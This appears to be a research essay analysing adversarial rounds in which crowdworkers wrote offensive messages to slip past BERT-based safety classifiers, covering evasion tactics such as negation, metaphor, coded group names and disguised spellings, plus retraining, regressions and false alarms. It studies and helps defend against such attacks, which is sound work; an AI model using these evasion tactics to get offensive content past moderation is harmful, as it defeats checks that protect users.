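| Figurative language | 11% | 19% | +8 ± 10 |
| Requires world knowledge | 8% | 14% | +6 ± 9 |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% | +3 ± 6 |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% | −32 ± 13 |
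| Against a protected class | 16% | 25% | +9 ± 11 |
| Against a non-protected class | 18% | 16% | −2 ± 10 |
| Sexual | 8% | 14% | +6 ± 9 |
| Violent | 10% | 15% | +5 ± 9 |

Only profanity, bullying and, narrowly, negation differ by more than the margin. A stricter test for small samples would leave negation just short, but the word count supports it, since "not" also became about twice as common. (Readers found negation roughly four times as often as the search found "not", presumably because they also counted words like "never" and "don't".)

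Figurative language, world knowledge and sarcasm were all more common in the adversarial messages, but each increase could be due to chance. Together, they were marked 22 times in the ordinary messages and 39 times in the adversarial ones. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for this combined increase if no message had more than one of these features, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

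In their introduction, Dinan and colleagues say that the attacks moved from profanity towards figurative language, negation and world knowledge over the rounds. However, the only features they counted in every round were profanity and the word "not". Human annotators saw adversarial messages only from round 1, so no one measured whether figurative language, or implicit offence in general, increased from one round to the next.

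The attackers probably made little use of disguised spellings such as "st.upid", which had fooled Perspective and which a word list would miss. Human readers found no profanity in the 100 adversarial messages, and they would probably have recognised a disguised swear word. If they counted disguised swear words as profanity, such words probably appeared in no more than about 3% of the round 1 messages.

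At least 75 of the 100 ordinary messages contained neither profanity nor another offending word, but A0 flagged 58% of the ordinary messages that Dinan and colleagues held out for testing. A0 must therefore have flagged many messages that contained no such word. It had probably also learned phrases that people typically use to attack someone directly, which would help explain why bullying fell so sharply.

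### Why these messages got through

Negation can turn a compliment into an insult, as in "You're not very bright" (an invented example). A classifier that gives too little weight to "not" will miss such insults. It will also flag sentences that negate an insult, the kind of false alarm that Hosseini and colleagues found in Perspective. BERT's layers can combine "not" with the words around it, but the classifier still has to learn from examples that the combination is offensive.

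In figurative attacks, the offence lies in a comparison. For example, Dinan and colleagues found the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass" in the attacks. None of its words is offensive on its own, so a reader has to recognise that the snakes are people and that the comparison accuses them of treachery.

Other messages depended on facts about the world, such as that many cultures consider eating cats offensive. A sentence about eating cats can have the same grammar as one about eating chicken, so a classifier needs to connect the fact about cats with offensiveness. BERT may have learned the fact from its pretraining text, but the Wikipedia comments probably contained few examples that made the connection.

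Sarcasm uses words of praise, and the offence comes from the mismatch between those words and the situation. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) discusses a comment that called a beauty contestant's intelligence "breathtaking" after the contestant answered a question poorly. Without that answer, even a person could take the comment as sincere. Sarcasm may have been rare in the single-turn task because a message had no earlier conversation to supply the situation.

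### Selection by the classifier and choices by the workers

The successful messages may have been less explicit because A0 rejected the explicit ones, because workers wrote fewer of them, or both. The word counts cover only the successful messages, so they can't separate these causes.

The attackers must have written differently from the other workers, because A0 flagged 58% of the other workers' held-out ordinary messages but only 25.7% of all the messages sent as attacks in round 1. Harmless messages among the attacks would also lower the flagged share, but they would have to make up around 60% of all attempts to explain the whole gap, assuming that A0 flags 5% of harmless messages.

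The pass rate also limits how much A0's rejections could have changed the mix of messages. If a share $s$ of the successful messages has some feature, then the share $a$ among all attempts must lie in the range

$$0.743\,s \;\le\; a \;\le\; 0.743\,s + 0.257$$

The lower end applies if none of the rejected messages had the feature, and the upper end if all of them did. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the readers' sample was typical of the successful messages.

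| Feature | Ordinary messages | Successful attacks, round 1 | All attempts, round 1 (calculated range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed obscenity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% to 27.6% |
| "Not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 4.3% to 30.0% |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% | 20.8% to 46.5% |

The attackers wrote less bullying than the other workers did, even if every message A0 rejected was bullying. They also used "not" more often, even if none of the rejected messages contained it. Both differences are slightly larger than sampling error. But A0's rejections alone could explain the fall in profanity, because the attackers may have sworn as much as the other workers in the messages they submitted.

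The reason the attackers wrote differently is less clear. They could learn from each rejection, but the instructions had already told them to write something the system would mark "OK", so many may have avoided plain insults from the start. The assigned topics, such as Gouda cheese, may also have left less room for personal insults. The paper doesn't make clear whether the workers who wrote ordinary messages received topics too.

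In rounds 2 and 3, the classifiers rejected most of the attempts, so selection could have changed the mix much more. Workers may have turned to "not" in round 3 because it worked, or A2 may have let through more of the messages that contained it. The attempts themselves also changed, since A0 flagged a smaller share of them in round 3 than in round 2. Word counts for the rejected messages would help settle the question, but Dinan and colleagues give none.

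### Implicit abuse

Researchers call abuse of this kind implicit. Waseem and colleagues classify abusive language by whether it targets a particular person or a group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse is unambiguous, while implicit abuse depends on what the words suggest beyond their literal meaning. Waseem and colleagues thought that keyword lists could help find explicit abuse but might be impractical for implicit abuse, since people can give almost any word a hidden meaning. Users of some forums, for example, had adopted the names of technology companies as code for ethnic slurs.

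This division helps explain the fall in bullying. The survey *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) calls cyberbullying a classic example of abuse that is both explicit and aimed at one person, which is the easiest kind for people and machines to detect. The rise in offence against protected classes from 16% to 25% is within the margin of error, but it would also fit, because abuse of groups is harder to detect.

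*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition, counting a statement as implicit if it contains no profanity, slurs or swear words. By a similar test, about 82% of the ordinary messages from 2019 would be implicit, and between 97% and 99% of the adversarial ones. This test counts too many messages as implicit, because abuse can be explicit without obscene words. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here". The profanity counts from 2019 are therefore good evidence that obscene words became rarer but weaker evidence that the meaning became more indirect.

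Hartvigsen and colleagues also automated the attack, using the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half harmless. For 14,174 of these, a classifier scored the possible next words as GPT-3 wrote, and the program favoured wording that the classifier would misclassify. Of the statements produced this way, 99.7% contained no profanity or slurs, compared with 98.1% of the rest. The difference was small because the researchers had already prompted GPT-3 with examples that mostly avoided such words.

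In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) studied implicit hate that people had written on their own rather than for a classifier task. They took tweets from American hate groups, removed those with explicit keywords, and had crowdworkers and trained assistants label the rest. In their final collection, 3.2% of the hateful tweets contained expletives, close to the share in the first adversarial round.

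Perspective had an F1 of 55.2 on distinguishing implicit hate from harmless tweets. A BERT classifier trained on the collection reached 68.9, and the best variant reached 70.4. Training on implicit examples helped, but many errors remained. ElSherief and colleagues also tried adding information about people, groups and concepts from two public databases. This brought no improvement, so supplying world knowledge seems to take more than attaching facts to the words in a message.

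They then examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed. Misleading or slanted descriptions of people and groups appeared in 25% of them, implied connections between statements in 19%, idioms or colloquial phrases in 17%, irony in 15%, and metaphor in only 7%. These are shares of the errors, so they partly reflect how common each device was. Irony's miss rate was also comparatively low: the classifier missed 9.3% of the tweets in that category, but 36.3% of those in the incitement category, which includes praise for hate groups. However, some of the ironic tweets may have been easy to detect because an earlier BERT classifier had helped to select them.

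### How well current language models detect implicit offence

Large language models now detect most hateful text that wasn't selected for subtlety. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on an earlier collection of machine-written texts with human labels. It detected 91.8% of the hateful texts, with a precision of 81.7%.

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) found almost the same recall for that model on hateful posts written by people. They then made the posts harder to recognise as hateful by using software to rewrite each one as a seemingly reasonable argument for the same hostile conclusion. One further version replaced the target group's name with a coded reference, and another hid the hostility behind disclaimers and hints.

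| Version of the text | Flagged by GPT-5-mini | Flagged by three BERT-type classifiers, average | Confirmed as hostile by human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 91.6% | 57.3% | not given |
| Reasonable-sounding argument | 70.4% | 16.8% | 85% |
| Coded name for the group | 49.4% | 11.3% | 76% |
| Disclaimers and hints | 49.8% | 6.8% | 64% |

GPT-5-mini missed half of the most disguised texts, but human readers did not find the intended hostility in many of those either. Its recall on texts that readers confirmed as hostile would be at most 83%, 65% and 78% for the three rewritten versions (calculated from the published shares). The true figures are probably lower, because these assume that readers would confirm every text the model flagged. The main test also contained no harmless text, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

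Su and colleagues tested whether models failed because they did not work out the unstated step in the argument. When the researchers supplied that step, the small model Qwen3-4B flagged 92.4% of the most disguised texts, up from 23.0%. They concluded that missing inferences cause most of the failures. But the added step can be an open accusation, such as that a group harms the community, so the model was also judging a more explicit text.

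In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) tested models on jokes from the internet, including harmless ones. GPT-5.2 identified 87.9% of the implicitly harmful English jokes and 90.4% of the explicit ones, a difference within sampling error. Its accuracy on all the English jokes was 90.3%, so it wasn't flagging every joke as harmful. Gemini 3 Pro did better on implicit jokes than on explicit ones (65.3% against 57.3%). Implicit wording therefore did not make harmful English jokes much harder for these two models to identify, although some of the jokes may have been in their training data.

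The gap was larger in Arabic, where GPT-5.2 found 71.9% of the implicit jokes and 85.6% of the explicit ones. In Persian, *ParsHate* (2026) reports an F1 of 84 on explicit hate for a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, but only 4 on sarcasm and figurative language and 2 on cultural or historical references. The model did worst on these references even though they were the most common type of implicit hate in the collection, at 48%. Part of the gap between explicit and implicit hate may come from the smaller number of implicit examples, since false alarms lower F1 more when a class is rare.

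## Retraining, what each new classifier caught, and the false alarms

Dinan and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round, and each new version caught between 50% and 70% of the held-out messages from that round that the previous version had missed. The new versions also flagged more harmless text than A0 did, both in Wikipedia comments and in friendly chat.

### The training recipe

The workers wrote only offensive messages, so Dinan and colleagues added nine safe utterances from ConvAI2 for each one, roughly matching the share of offensive comments in the Wikipedia data. They then split each round's data into three parts.

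| Part of each round | Adversarial messages | Safe utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 | 7,200 |
| Validation, for choosing settings | 100 | 900 |
| Test (held out) | 100 | 900 |

Each retraining also included the Wikipedia training set, which is far larger than the adversarial sets. Pooling all the data would have made adversarial messages about 0.7% of A1's training examples and 1.7% of A3's (calculated from the sizes of the sets). A mixing weight corrects for this by setting how often training draws on each collection. Dinan and colleagues tuned the weight on the validation messages but did not publish the values for A1, A2 and A3. An example command on their data release page gives the Wikipedia comments a weight of 0.6 and the adversarial and ordinary collections 0.2 each, but it trains a different network.

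The weight given to each round's entries in training can affect how well the classifier performs. In their rounds of hate speech attacks, Vidgen and colleagues repeated the first round's entries five times in the training data and the second round's a hundred times. The resulting classifier scored about two points higher on the third round's test set than one trained on the same entries without repetition.

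Training itself used cross-entropy, a standard penalty that depends on the probability a classifier gives to the correct label:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct label})$$

A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

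In the last step, Dinan and colleagues adjusted the final bias, a constant added to the score that decides between offensive and safe. A higher bias towards "offensive" makes the classifier flag more messages but doesn't change how it ranks them by offensiveness. They tuned the bias of A1, A2 and A3 for the best F1 on the adversarial validation sets, not on Wikipedia comments.

This choice probably encouraged false alarms. Let $C$ be the number of messages correctly flagged, $G$ the number flagged in total and $O$ the number that are offensive. Then

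$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{G + O}$$

Flagging one more message that has a probability $p$ of being offensive adds, on average, $2p$ to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is greater than half the current F1. If the best F1 a classifier can reach is 0.90, it should flag anything with at least a 45% chance of being offensive. If the best is 0.68, about A3's score on the adversarial test, it should flag anything above 34%. This reasoning is not in the paper, and it assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. It implies that tuning on harder messages produces a classifier that flags more of the doubtful ones, even if it has learned nothing false about them.

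### Recall on held-out messages

The table gives the share of each round's held-out adversarial messages that each classifier flagged.

| Held-out messages | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0% | 70% | 81% | 86% |
| Round 2 | 0% | 0% | 57% | 59% |
| Round 3 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 50% |

Each percentage comes from 100 messages, so the margin of error is about ten points for figures near 50% and seven for the 86%. The fall in first-time recall from A1's 70% to A3's 50% is larger than chance would usually produce, but chance might explain the change from A1 to A2 or from A2 to A3 by itself.

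The zeros were inevitable because each round admitted only messages that every classifier in use had passed. A2 could score zero and still do well on the attacks as a whole, since it flagged 81% of all the messages workers sent in round 3.

These recall figures also give a rough check on whether workers changed their attacks. In round 1, 74.3% of messages passed A0, and A1 would have missed 30% of those. If workers had resent the same messages in round 2, about 22% would have passed both classifiers, give or take seven percentage points. The actual figure was 31.1%, so workers had probably found some new ways to get past them.

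Applied to A3, the calculation gives a minimum. If workers had repeated their round 3 attempts against A0 and A3, at least 9% would have passed, because A3 misses half of the 18.3% that had passed before. The true figure would be higher if A3 also missed some messages that A2 had caught, or if workers adapted again. (Both calculations assume that the held-out messages are typical of their round.)

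The published summary of all three rounds makes the progress look smoother than it was, as a test-by-test comparison of A2 and A3 shows. Over the 300 held-out adversarial messages, A1's F1 is 40.6, A2's is 55.5 and A3's is 67.6. But A1 and A2 could each only score zero on one round, while A3 had no such round because no one used it to select single-turn messages.

| Test set | F1 of A2 | F1 of A3 |
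|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 (forced) | 59.9 |

A3 scores slightly lower than A2 on every test where A2 could score above zero. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but these tests provide no evidence that the third retraining improved the classifier in general, so the evidence for A3 comes only from round 3. The evidence for the second retraining is stronger, since A2 caught 11 more of the 100 round 1 messages than A1 did without flagging more of the safe chat utterances.

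The appendix also contains a misprint that affects anyone reading the combined scores. Its "all rounds" section for the adversarial test has no row for recall, and the precision row lists 46.0 for A2 and 65.0 for A3. These are the recall figures, as one can see by averaging the three rounds: 81, 57 and 0 for A2, and 86, 59 and 50 for A3. One can work out the missing precision from the F1 and the recall. For A3 it is

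$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{recall}}{2 \times \text{recall} - F_1} = \frac{67.59 \times 65}{130 - 67.59} \approx 70.4$$

For A2 the same formula gives 70.0. Precision hardly changed between A2 and A3, although the printed figures, taken at face value, would mean that more than half of A2's flags were wrong and that precision then rose by 19 points.

A more serious doubt about the recall figures is that the same workers may have written both the training and the test messages. Dinan and colleagues do not report reserving any worker's messages entirely for testing. If a worker reused a successful phrase, a random split could put some versions in the training data and others in the test set, and the classifier could catch the test versions by recognising the phrase.

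Vidgen and colleagues ran into this problem in their second round. Their classifier did well on test entries by the annotators who had written its training data, but its performance "dropped substantially" on entries by other annotators. Some annotators had also been filling in templates, changing only the group attacked, so the researchers banned the practice. From then on, they evaluated every classifier on test sets in which about half the entries came from people who had written none of the training data. The assigned topics in the 2019 task made such repetition harder, but the recall figures of 70%, 57% and 50% may still overestimate recall on attacks by new people.

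### Messages that A1 caught and A2 missed

A1 flagged 22 of the 100 held-out messages from round 3. A2 had passed all of them, even though it had trained on everything A1 had, plus another round of attacks. Software engineers call it a regression when a new version gets something wrong that the old version got right.

Forgetting is one possible explanation, since a neural network that trains on new examples can get worse at handling old ones. To guard against this, each retraining includes the data from all earlier rounds. A2 caught more of the round 1 messages than A1 did, so there is no sign that it forgot them. But it may still have lost something A1 had learned that helped classify messages neither had seen.

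The loss may also be unrelated to the new data. The published procedure calls for a new model after each round, so A2 was probably trained separately from A1. Even two runs on identical data give different results. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained BERT twice on each of seven language tasks and changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the starting values of the last layer. On six tasks, between 2% and 4.4% of the test items were ones that the first network got right and the second got wrong. On the seventh, which had only about 2,500 training examples, the figure was 11.4%.

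The 22% is a share of the messages that had already got past A2, which were only 18.3% of what workers sent. Messages that A1 would have flagged and A2 let through therefore make up about 4% of all round 3 attempts (22% of 18.3%, again assuming that the held-out messages are typical). That is within the range that Xie and colleagues found from a change of seed alone. Workers were also searching for A2's weak spots, which would push the share up. A1 wrongly flagged almost the same number of safe chat utterances as A2 (61 against 59), so it wasn't simply quicker to flag things. Forgetting therefore isn't needed to explain the 22 messages, although it can't be ruled out.

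Retraining can also cause real losses. Vidgen and colleagues averaged each classifier's scores over five training runs, which removes most of the random variation of a single run. Their starting classifier scored 66.1 on the third round's test set, and the one retrained after the first round scored 62.9. The standard deviations were 1.0 and 1.3, so the drop is too large to attribute to the random seed. Retraining with two further rounds of data raised the score above that of the starting classifier.

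Some of the round 3 messages must have been borderline cases that A2 only just classified as safe, and a second copy of A2 trained with a different seed would probably have caught some of them. A1 caught 22% of round 3 with less data than A2 and no messages from round 2 or 3. A fair baseline for A3's 50% is therefore probably around 20% or higher, not the zero in A2's column. Dinan and colleagues could have measured this baseline by training A2 again and testing the copy on round 3. The gap between 22% and 50% is well beyond chance, so A3 probably did learn something from the third round, but less than the table suggests. The same caution applies to the first-time recall of A1 and A2.

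Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, looked for signs of lasting fixes in Nie and colleagues' passage task. An expert tagged the reasoning behind each of 3,200 examples. Reasoning about numbers played a part in 40.8% of examples from the first round, 38.5% from the second and 20.3% from the third. Williams and colleagues had expected such a decline if retraining fixed a weakness and later models didn't forget what they had learned, because fewer attacks of that kind would then succeed. But the new kinds of text in the third round may also have offered fewer numbers to ask about. Nobody has published comparable tags for rounds 2 and 3 of the offensive messages, so we can't tell whether an old kind of attack started working again against A2.

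Xie and colleagues reduced regressions by replacing the single new network with a majority vote of five. The average share of items that went from right to wrong fell from 4.3% to 1.9%. Training the new network to imitate the old one's predictions on items that would otherwise go from right to wrong reduced the share to 3.0%. In the 2019 setting, running A1 alongside A2 and flagging any message that either classified as offensive would have caught the 22 messages, but it would also have added A1's false alarms to A2's.

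Larger models still have this problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming problems, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its old version had solved. They looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update would make wrong, so that a system could send those questions back to the old version. No single signal worked best for every task or update.

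### The growth in false alarms

Recall on Wikipedia comments rose with each retraining, and precision fell by more.

| | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on Wikipedia comments | 81.5% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Precision on Wikipedia comments | 85.3% | 78.6% | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| Harmless Wikipedia comments flagged, of about 14,380 (calculated) | 220 | 360 | 490 | 550 |
| Safe chat utterances flagged, of 2,700 (calculated) | 37 | 61 | 59 | 82 |

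Compared with A0, A3 caught about 70 more offensive Wikipedia comments and wrongly flagged about 320 more harmless ones. That is between four and five extra false alarms for each extra catch.

Part of this change may come from each classifier's threshold for flagging a comment as offensive, which depends on its bias setting. Dinan and colleagues set A3's bias to suit adversarial messages, and a different bias might have raised its Wikipedia precision again while lowering recall somewhat. Precision and recall at a range of bias settings would show whether A3 had become worse at ranking Wikipedia comments by offensiveness or was only flagging more of them, but the paper reports just one setting per classifier.

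Some of the extra "false alarms" may also be comments that the attack workers would have called offensive. A3 had learned from their broader definition but was scored against the Wikipedia labels.

That explanation does not work for the chat utterances, because two people had checked each one against the workers' own standard. The count of 82 comes from A3's scores on the adversarial test. A3 caught 195 of the 300 offensive messages, and its F1 of 67.59 means it flagged about 277 messages, so 82 were false alarms. Each of the four classifiers has the same number of false alarms on the ordinary test as on the adversarial one, so the two tests appear to share their safe utterances. The rise from 37 to 82 is well beyond chance.

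A3 thus flagged about 3% of safe utterances, which sounds low. How much it matters again depends on how rare offence is. If a share $\pi$ of messages is offensive, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of the offensive messages and a share $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A3's precision on the adversarial test is 70%, but it would be lower if offensive messages were rarer than the one in ten in the test sets. If 100 of 10,000 messages were offensive, and those were as hard as the adversarial ones, A3 would catch 65 of them and wrongly flag about 300 of the other 9,900. Only about 18% of its flags would then be right.

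The result is slightly better if the 100 offensive messages are ordinary ones. A3 would then catch 92, and about 23% of its flags would be right. A0 would catch only 58, but it would raise about 136 false alarms, so about 30% of its flags would be right. Whether A3 is the better choice depends on what happens to a flagged message. Many false alarms are acceptable if a chatbot changes the subject, but not if a website deletes the message or bans the writer.

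*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) warns that users may not tolerate even a small increase in false positives unless the system also becomes noticeably more useful. The warning draws on psychological research showing that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. It seems especially relevant here, because most users of a polite chatbot would notice the false alarms but never see the attacks that the classifier stopped.

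### Attacks in one direction

Workers could beat the classifier only by getting an offensive message past it, so they had no incentive to write harmless messages that it would wrongly flag. The safe utterances in each round came from existing conversations, and Dinan and colleagues did not select the ones that the previous classifier had got wrong. Each round therefore added 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier had missed, but no messages chosen because it had wrongly flagged them.

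Such data can make a classifier more likely to label sentences offensive. It might learn from "you're not very bright", for example, that "not" followed by praise is often an insult. It also needs inoffensive sentences like "I'm not very good at cooking" (another invented example) to learn when the pattern doesn't apply. ConvAI2 probably contains some of these, but it would contain the ones that a particular classifier gets wrong only by luck.

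Collecting only offensive messages can't be the whole cause, since S3, trained on ordinary messages with the same kind of safe utterances, flagged only 26 of the 2,700. The extra false alarms appeared when the offensive messages were adversarial. Adversarial messages contain few swear words and look more like harmless chat, so catching them requires a decision boundary closer to the safe messages, where hard safe examples matter most. Mislabelled attacks could also have contributed.

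Vidgen and colleagues let their annotators try to fool the classifier with either hateful or harmless entries. In the first round, 64.6% of the harmless entries fooled it, compared with 49.2% of the hateful ones. (Their text swaps these two figures, but only the version in their table is consistent with the overall rate of 54.7%.) False alarms were therefore the easier weakness to exploit, at least for that classifier, but the 2019 workers had no reason to look for them.

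From the second round on, annotators in the hate speech study created contrast sets by changing as little of each entry as possible to reverse its label. An annotator might make a hateful sentence about a minority harmless by replacing the minority with "the local council", or by denying the claim, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". The two versions share most of their words, so the classifier can't separate them by vocabulary or topic and has to use the part that changed.

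Vidgen and colleagues tested the resulting classifiers on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 entries designed to expose specific weaknesses. About a third of the entries are harmless.

| Classifier | Correct on hateful entries | Correct on harmless entries |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90% | 48% |
| Retrained after round 1 | 91% | 67% |
| Retrained after round 3 | 95% | 93% |

After the first retraining, the classifier was less accurate on harmless entries than the starting classifier, even though annotators had tried to fool it with both hateful and harmless entries. Almost two thirds of the first round's entries were hateful, compared with 22% of the original training data, which may have made the classifier more likely to flag entries as hateful. By the last retraining, when half of the new entries were harmless and many were contrast sets, most of the false alarms had disappeared.

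This is encouraging evidence for collecting hard safe messages, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the amount of data, the instructions and the realism of the entries changed over the same rounds. Vidgen and colleagues also point out that HateCheck may not have been a fully independent test, since the list of weak points that annotators received in the second round resembled what it covers.

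The method also costs more than the 2019 one. Vidgen and colleagues paid their trained annotators £16 an hour over four months and had others check the entries. A cheaper change to the 2019 task would have been to let workers also score by writing a message that was fine to send to a stranger but that the classifier flagged. At least one other person would have had to check those messages, since workers could otherwise score by submitting insults and calling them harmless.

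### Safe and offensive messages from different sources

In the 2019 rounds, the offensive and safe messages also came from different sources. Workers wrote every offensive message in the attack task, and every safe one came from ConvAI2. People in ConvAI2 talk about their jobs, pets and hobbies, often in the first person, while the attack workers wrote single messages without any surrounding conversation, half the time about an assigned topic. A classifier could therefore reduce its training loss by learning to recognise ConvAI2-style chat and treating it as safe.

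The held-out test can't reveal such a shortcut, because its messages come from the same two sources, so a classifier could score just as well by spotting the source as by spotting the offence. If A3 relies on this shortcut, its false alarm rate could be higher than 3% on other kinds of harmless messages, such as a blunt joke between friends or an argument about football. The Wikipedia comments are a partial safeguard, because every classifier trained on them and they include both labels within a single source. A classifier that relied only on the source would do badly on that part of the training data, but one could still learn separate cues for Wikipedia comments and for chat.

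There is good evidence that the classifiers did not rely mainly on the shortcut of judging messages by their source. If A1 had flagged whatever workers typed into the attack window, it would have caught nearly all of the held-out round 1 messages, but it missed 30 of the 100. A3 missed half of those from round 3, though it had trained on 800 others from the same round and source. S3 had also trained on worker-written messages contrasted with ConvAI2 chat, and it flagged only 8 of the 100 round 3 messages. The source may still have had a weaker influence, for example on borderline messages, where a mention of a pet or a hobby might make a message look safe.

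The researchers could have tested this directly by asking the attack workers to write acceptable messages on the same topics, in the same task, and measuring how many A3 flagged. If A3 flagged far more than 3% of them, it would have learned something about the messages' source.

Later collections made the safe and offensive examples more comparable. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote both the hateful and the harmless entries. In the chatbot study by Xu and colleagues, safe and offensive messages come from the same conversations, so a classifier can't separate them by recognising which collection they came from. The training set has 42,049 safe messages and 27,225 offensive ones. But the attackers were trying to get offensive replies out of a chatbot, so the safe messages are just the rest of what was said, and nobody wrote them to trigger false alarms.

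## Whether adversarial messages teach more than ordinary ones

Each retraining gave the classifier more examples of what the workers considered offensive, and these might have helped even if nobody had written them to fool a classifier. To test this, Dinan and colleagues used the 3,000 ordinary messages as a control. They matched each thousand to one adversarial round, with the same split between training and testing and the same proportion of safe messages. S1 trained on the first thousand, S2 on the first two thousand and S3 on all three thousand, excluding the held-out messages. All three also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

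S3 and A3 therefore trained on the same number of collected messages, 2,400 each. The table compares their F1 scores.

| Test set | A0 | S3 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0 (forced) | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Each classifier did best on the kind of message it was trained on. Dinan and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained classifiers were more robust to attack and still performed reasonably on the other tests. They thought A3 had stopped improving on ordinary messages because it was "too optimized for adversarial tasks".

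A3 had higher recall than S3 on ordinary messages, although it had not trained on any. It caught 275 of the 300 held-out ordinary messages, while S3 caught 256. A3's F1 was lower only because it wrongly flagged 82 safe utterances, against S3's 26. A1, which trained on only 800 adversarial messages, also caught 256 of the ordinary ones, but with 61 false alarms. (These counts are calculated from the published scores.) Training on disguised attacks therefore didn't stop the classifiers from recognising plainer insults, probably in part because the Wikipedia comments contain many of those.

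### How far ordinary messages go

The next table shows how much each additional thousand ordinary messages helped.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on ordinary messages | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| Recall on adversarial messages, round 1 | 38% | 61% | 58% |
| Recall on adversarial messages, round 2 | 6% | 17% | 20% |
| Recall on adversarial messages, round 3 | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Safe utterances flagged, of 2,700 (calculated) | 21 | 34 | 26 |

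Models trained on ordinary messages caught many of the adversarial messages from round 1. A0 had missed all of them, but S1 caught 38% and S2 caught 61%, not far below A1's 70%. A0 therefore missed many of them because it lacked chat-like training examples labelled under the workers' definition. Some may also have been borderline cases that any newly trained network could have caught.

The third thousand ordinary messages brought no further gain against attacks. S2 caught 88 of the 300 adversarial messages and S3 caught 86. Workers sent about 10,000 messages over the three rounds to get 3,000 past the classifiers (calculated from the pass rates), and with the same effort they could have written about three times as many ordinary messages. Those extra messages would not have closed the gap if recall on attacks had really levelled off, but one classifier of each size is weak evidence that it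 had.

S3's recall fell from 58% in round 1 to 8% in round 3. Dinan and colleagues took the sharp drop between rounds 1 and 2 as "a clear indication" that classifiers need adversarial training data to withstand attacks. The drop alone doesn't show this, because rounds 2 and 3 admitted only messages that a retrained classifier had missed. Those rounds should be harder for almost any classifier, and they probably contain more mislabelled messages. A3 caught more than half of the same messages from those two rounds, which is better evidence for their claim.

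### Unequal thresholds

S3 and A3 also had different thresholds for flagging a message, because Dinan and colleagues tuned S3's bias on ordinary messages instead of adversarial ones. S3's threshold was near 44% and A3's near 34%, if each classifier used the threshold that gives the best F1. With a lower threshold, S3 would have caught more attacks and raised more false alarms.

A fairer comparison would give both classifiers the same false alarm rate. The paper doesn't include one, but a rough estimate is possible by assuming that a classifier's scores for offensive and safe messages form two bell curves of equal width. If it has recall $r$ at a false alarm rate $f$, its recall at another false alarm rate $f'$ is

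$$r' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(r) - \Phi^{-1}(f) + \Phi^{-1}(f')\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Test set | A3's recall | S3's recall | S3's recall at A3's false alarm rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Ordinary messages | 92% | 85% | 94% |
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 65% | 29% | 46% |

On this estimate, S3 would be slightly ahead on Wikipedia comments and about level with A3 on ordinary messages, where the two-point difference could be chance. A3's lead on adversarial messages would shrink from 36 points to 19. The 46% is the least certain figure, because messages selected for fooling particular classifiers are unlikely to follow a bell curve. Even so, different thresholds alone probably don't explain A3's lead on adversarial messages.

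### A1 and S3 on the round 3 messages

The adversarial tests also favour A3 because it trained on other messages from the same three rounds. Comparing A1 with S3 on the round 3 messages avoids this problem. Neither classifier trained on messages from that round, and the messages were selected using A0 and A2, not A1 or S3.

| Round 3 test | A1 | S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collected messages used in training | 800 adversarial | 2,400 ordinary |
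| Offensive messages caught, of 100 | 22 | 8 |
| Safe utterances flagged, of 900 (calculated) | 15 | 9 |

A1 caught nearly three times as many messages with a third of the training messages. S1, which had as many training messages as A1, caught 7. This is the paper's best evidence that adversarial messages are more useful than ordinary ones for training classifiers to catch new attacks.

The result rests on a difference of 14 messages. The paper doesn't report how many of the 8 messages A1 also caught. If it caught none of them, the two classifiers disagreed on 30 messages, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 about one time in 60. Any overlap would make chance a less likely explanation.

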